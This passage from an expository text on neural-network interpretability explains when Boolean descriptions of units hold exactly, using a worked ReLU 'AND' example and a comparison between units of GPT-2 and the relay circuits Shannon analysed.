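Boolean descriptions can still be useful for ordinary networks despite these failures. Suppose two features have strengths between 0.8 and 1.2 when present and 0 when absent. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) is then positive exactly when both are present. The description "on when both features are present" leaves out how much the unit's output varies, from 0.1 to 0.9, but it is true without exception. A researcher can use it to predict which inputs activate the unit and that removing either feature would switch it off.

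Exact numbers would have described the small trained networks with soft Boolean logic more precisely than the recovered formula did, but they would have made the formula harder to see.

Balogh compares the units of GPT-2 to the electrical relays that Claude Shannon analysed in 1937. Shannon could describe relay circuits with Boolean logic and ignore the strength of the current, because 5 and 50 milliamps both meant "on". The same simplification is safe in a neural network only if the next layer responds in nearly the same way to every value that counts as "on". Suppose a unit that computes "x₁ and x₂" outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 when both features are present. If the next unit has a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5, it is active for some pairs but not others, so predictions based on a circuit diagram that shows only "x₁ and x₂" will sometimes be wrong. With a weight of 20 and a bias of −1,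 the next unit is active for every pair, as the diagram implies.
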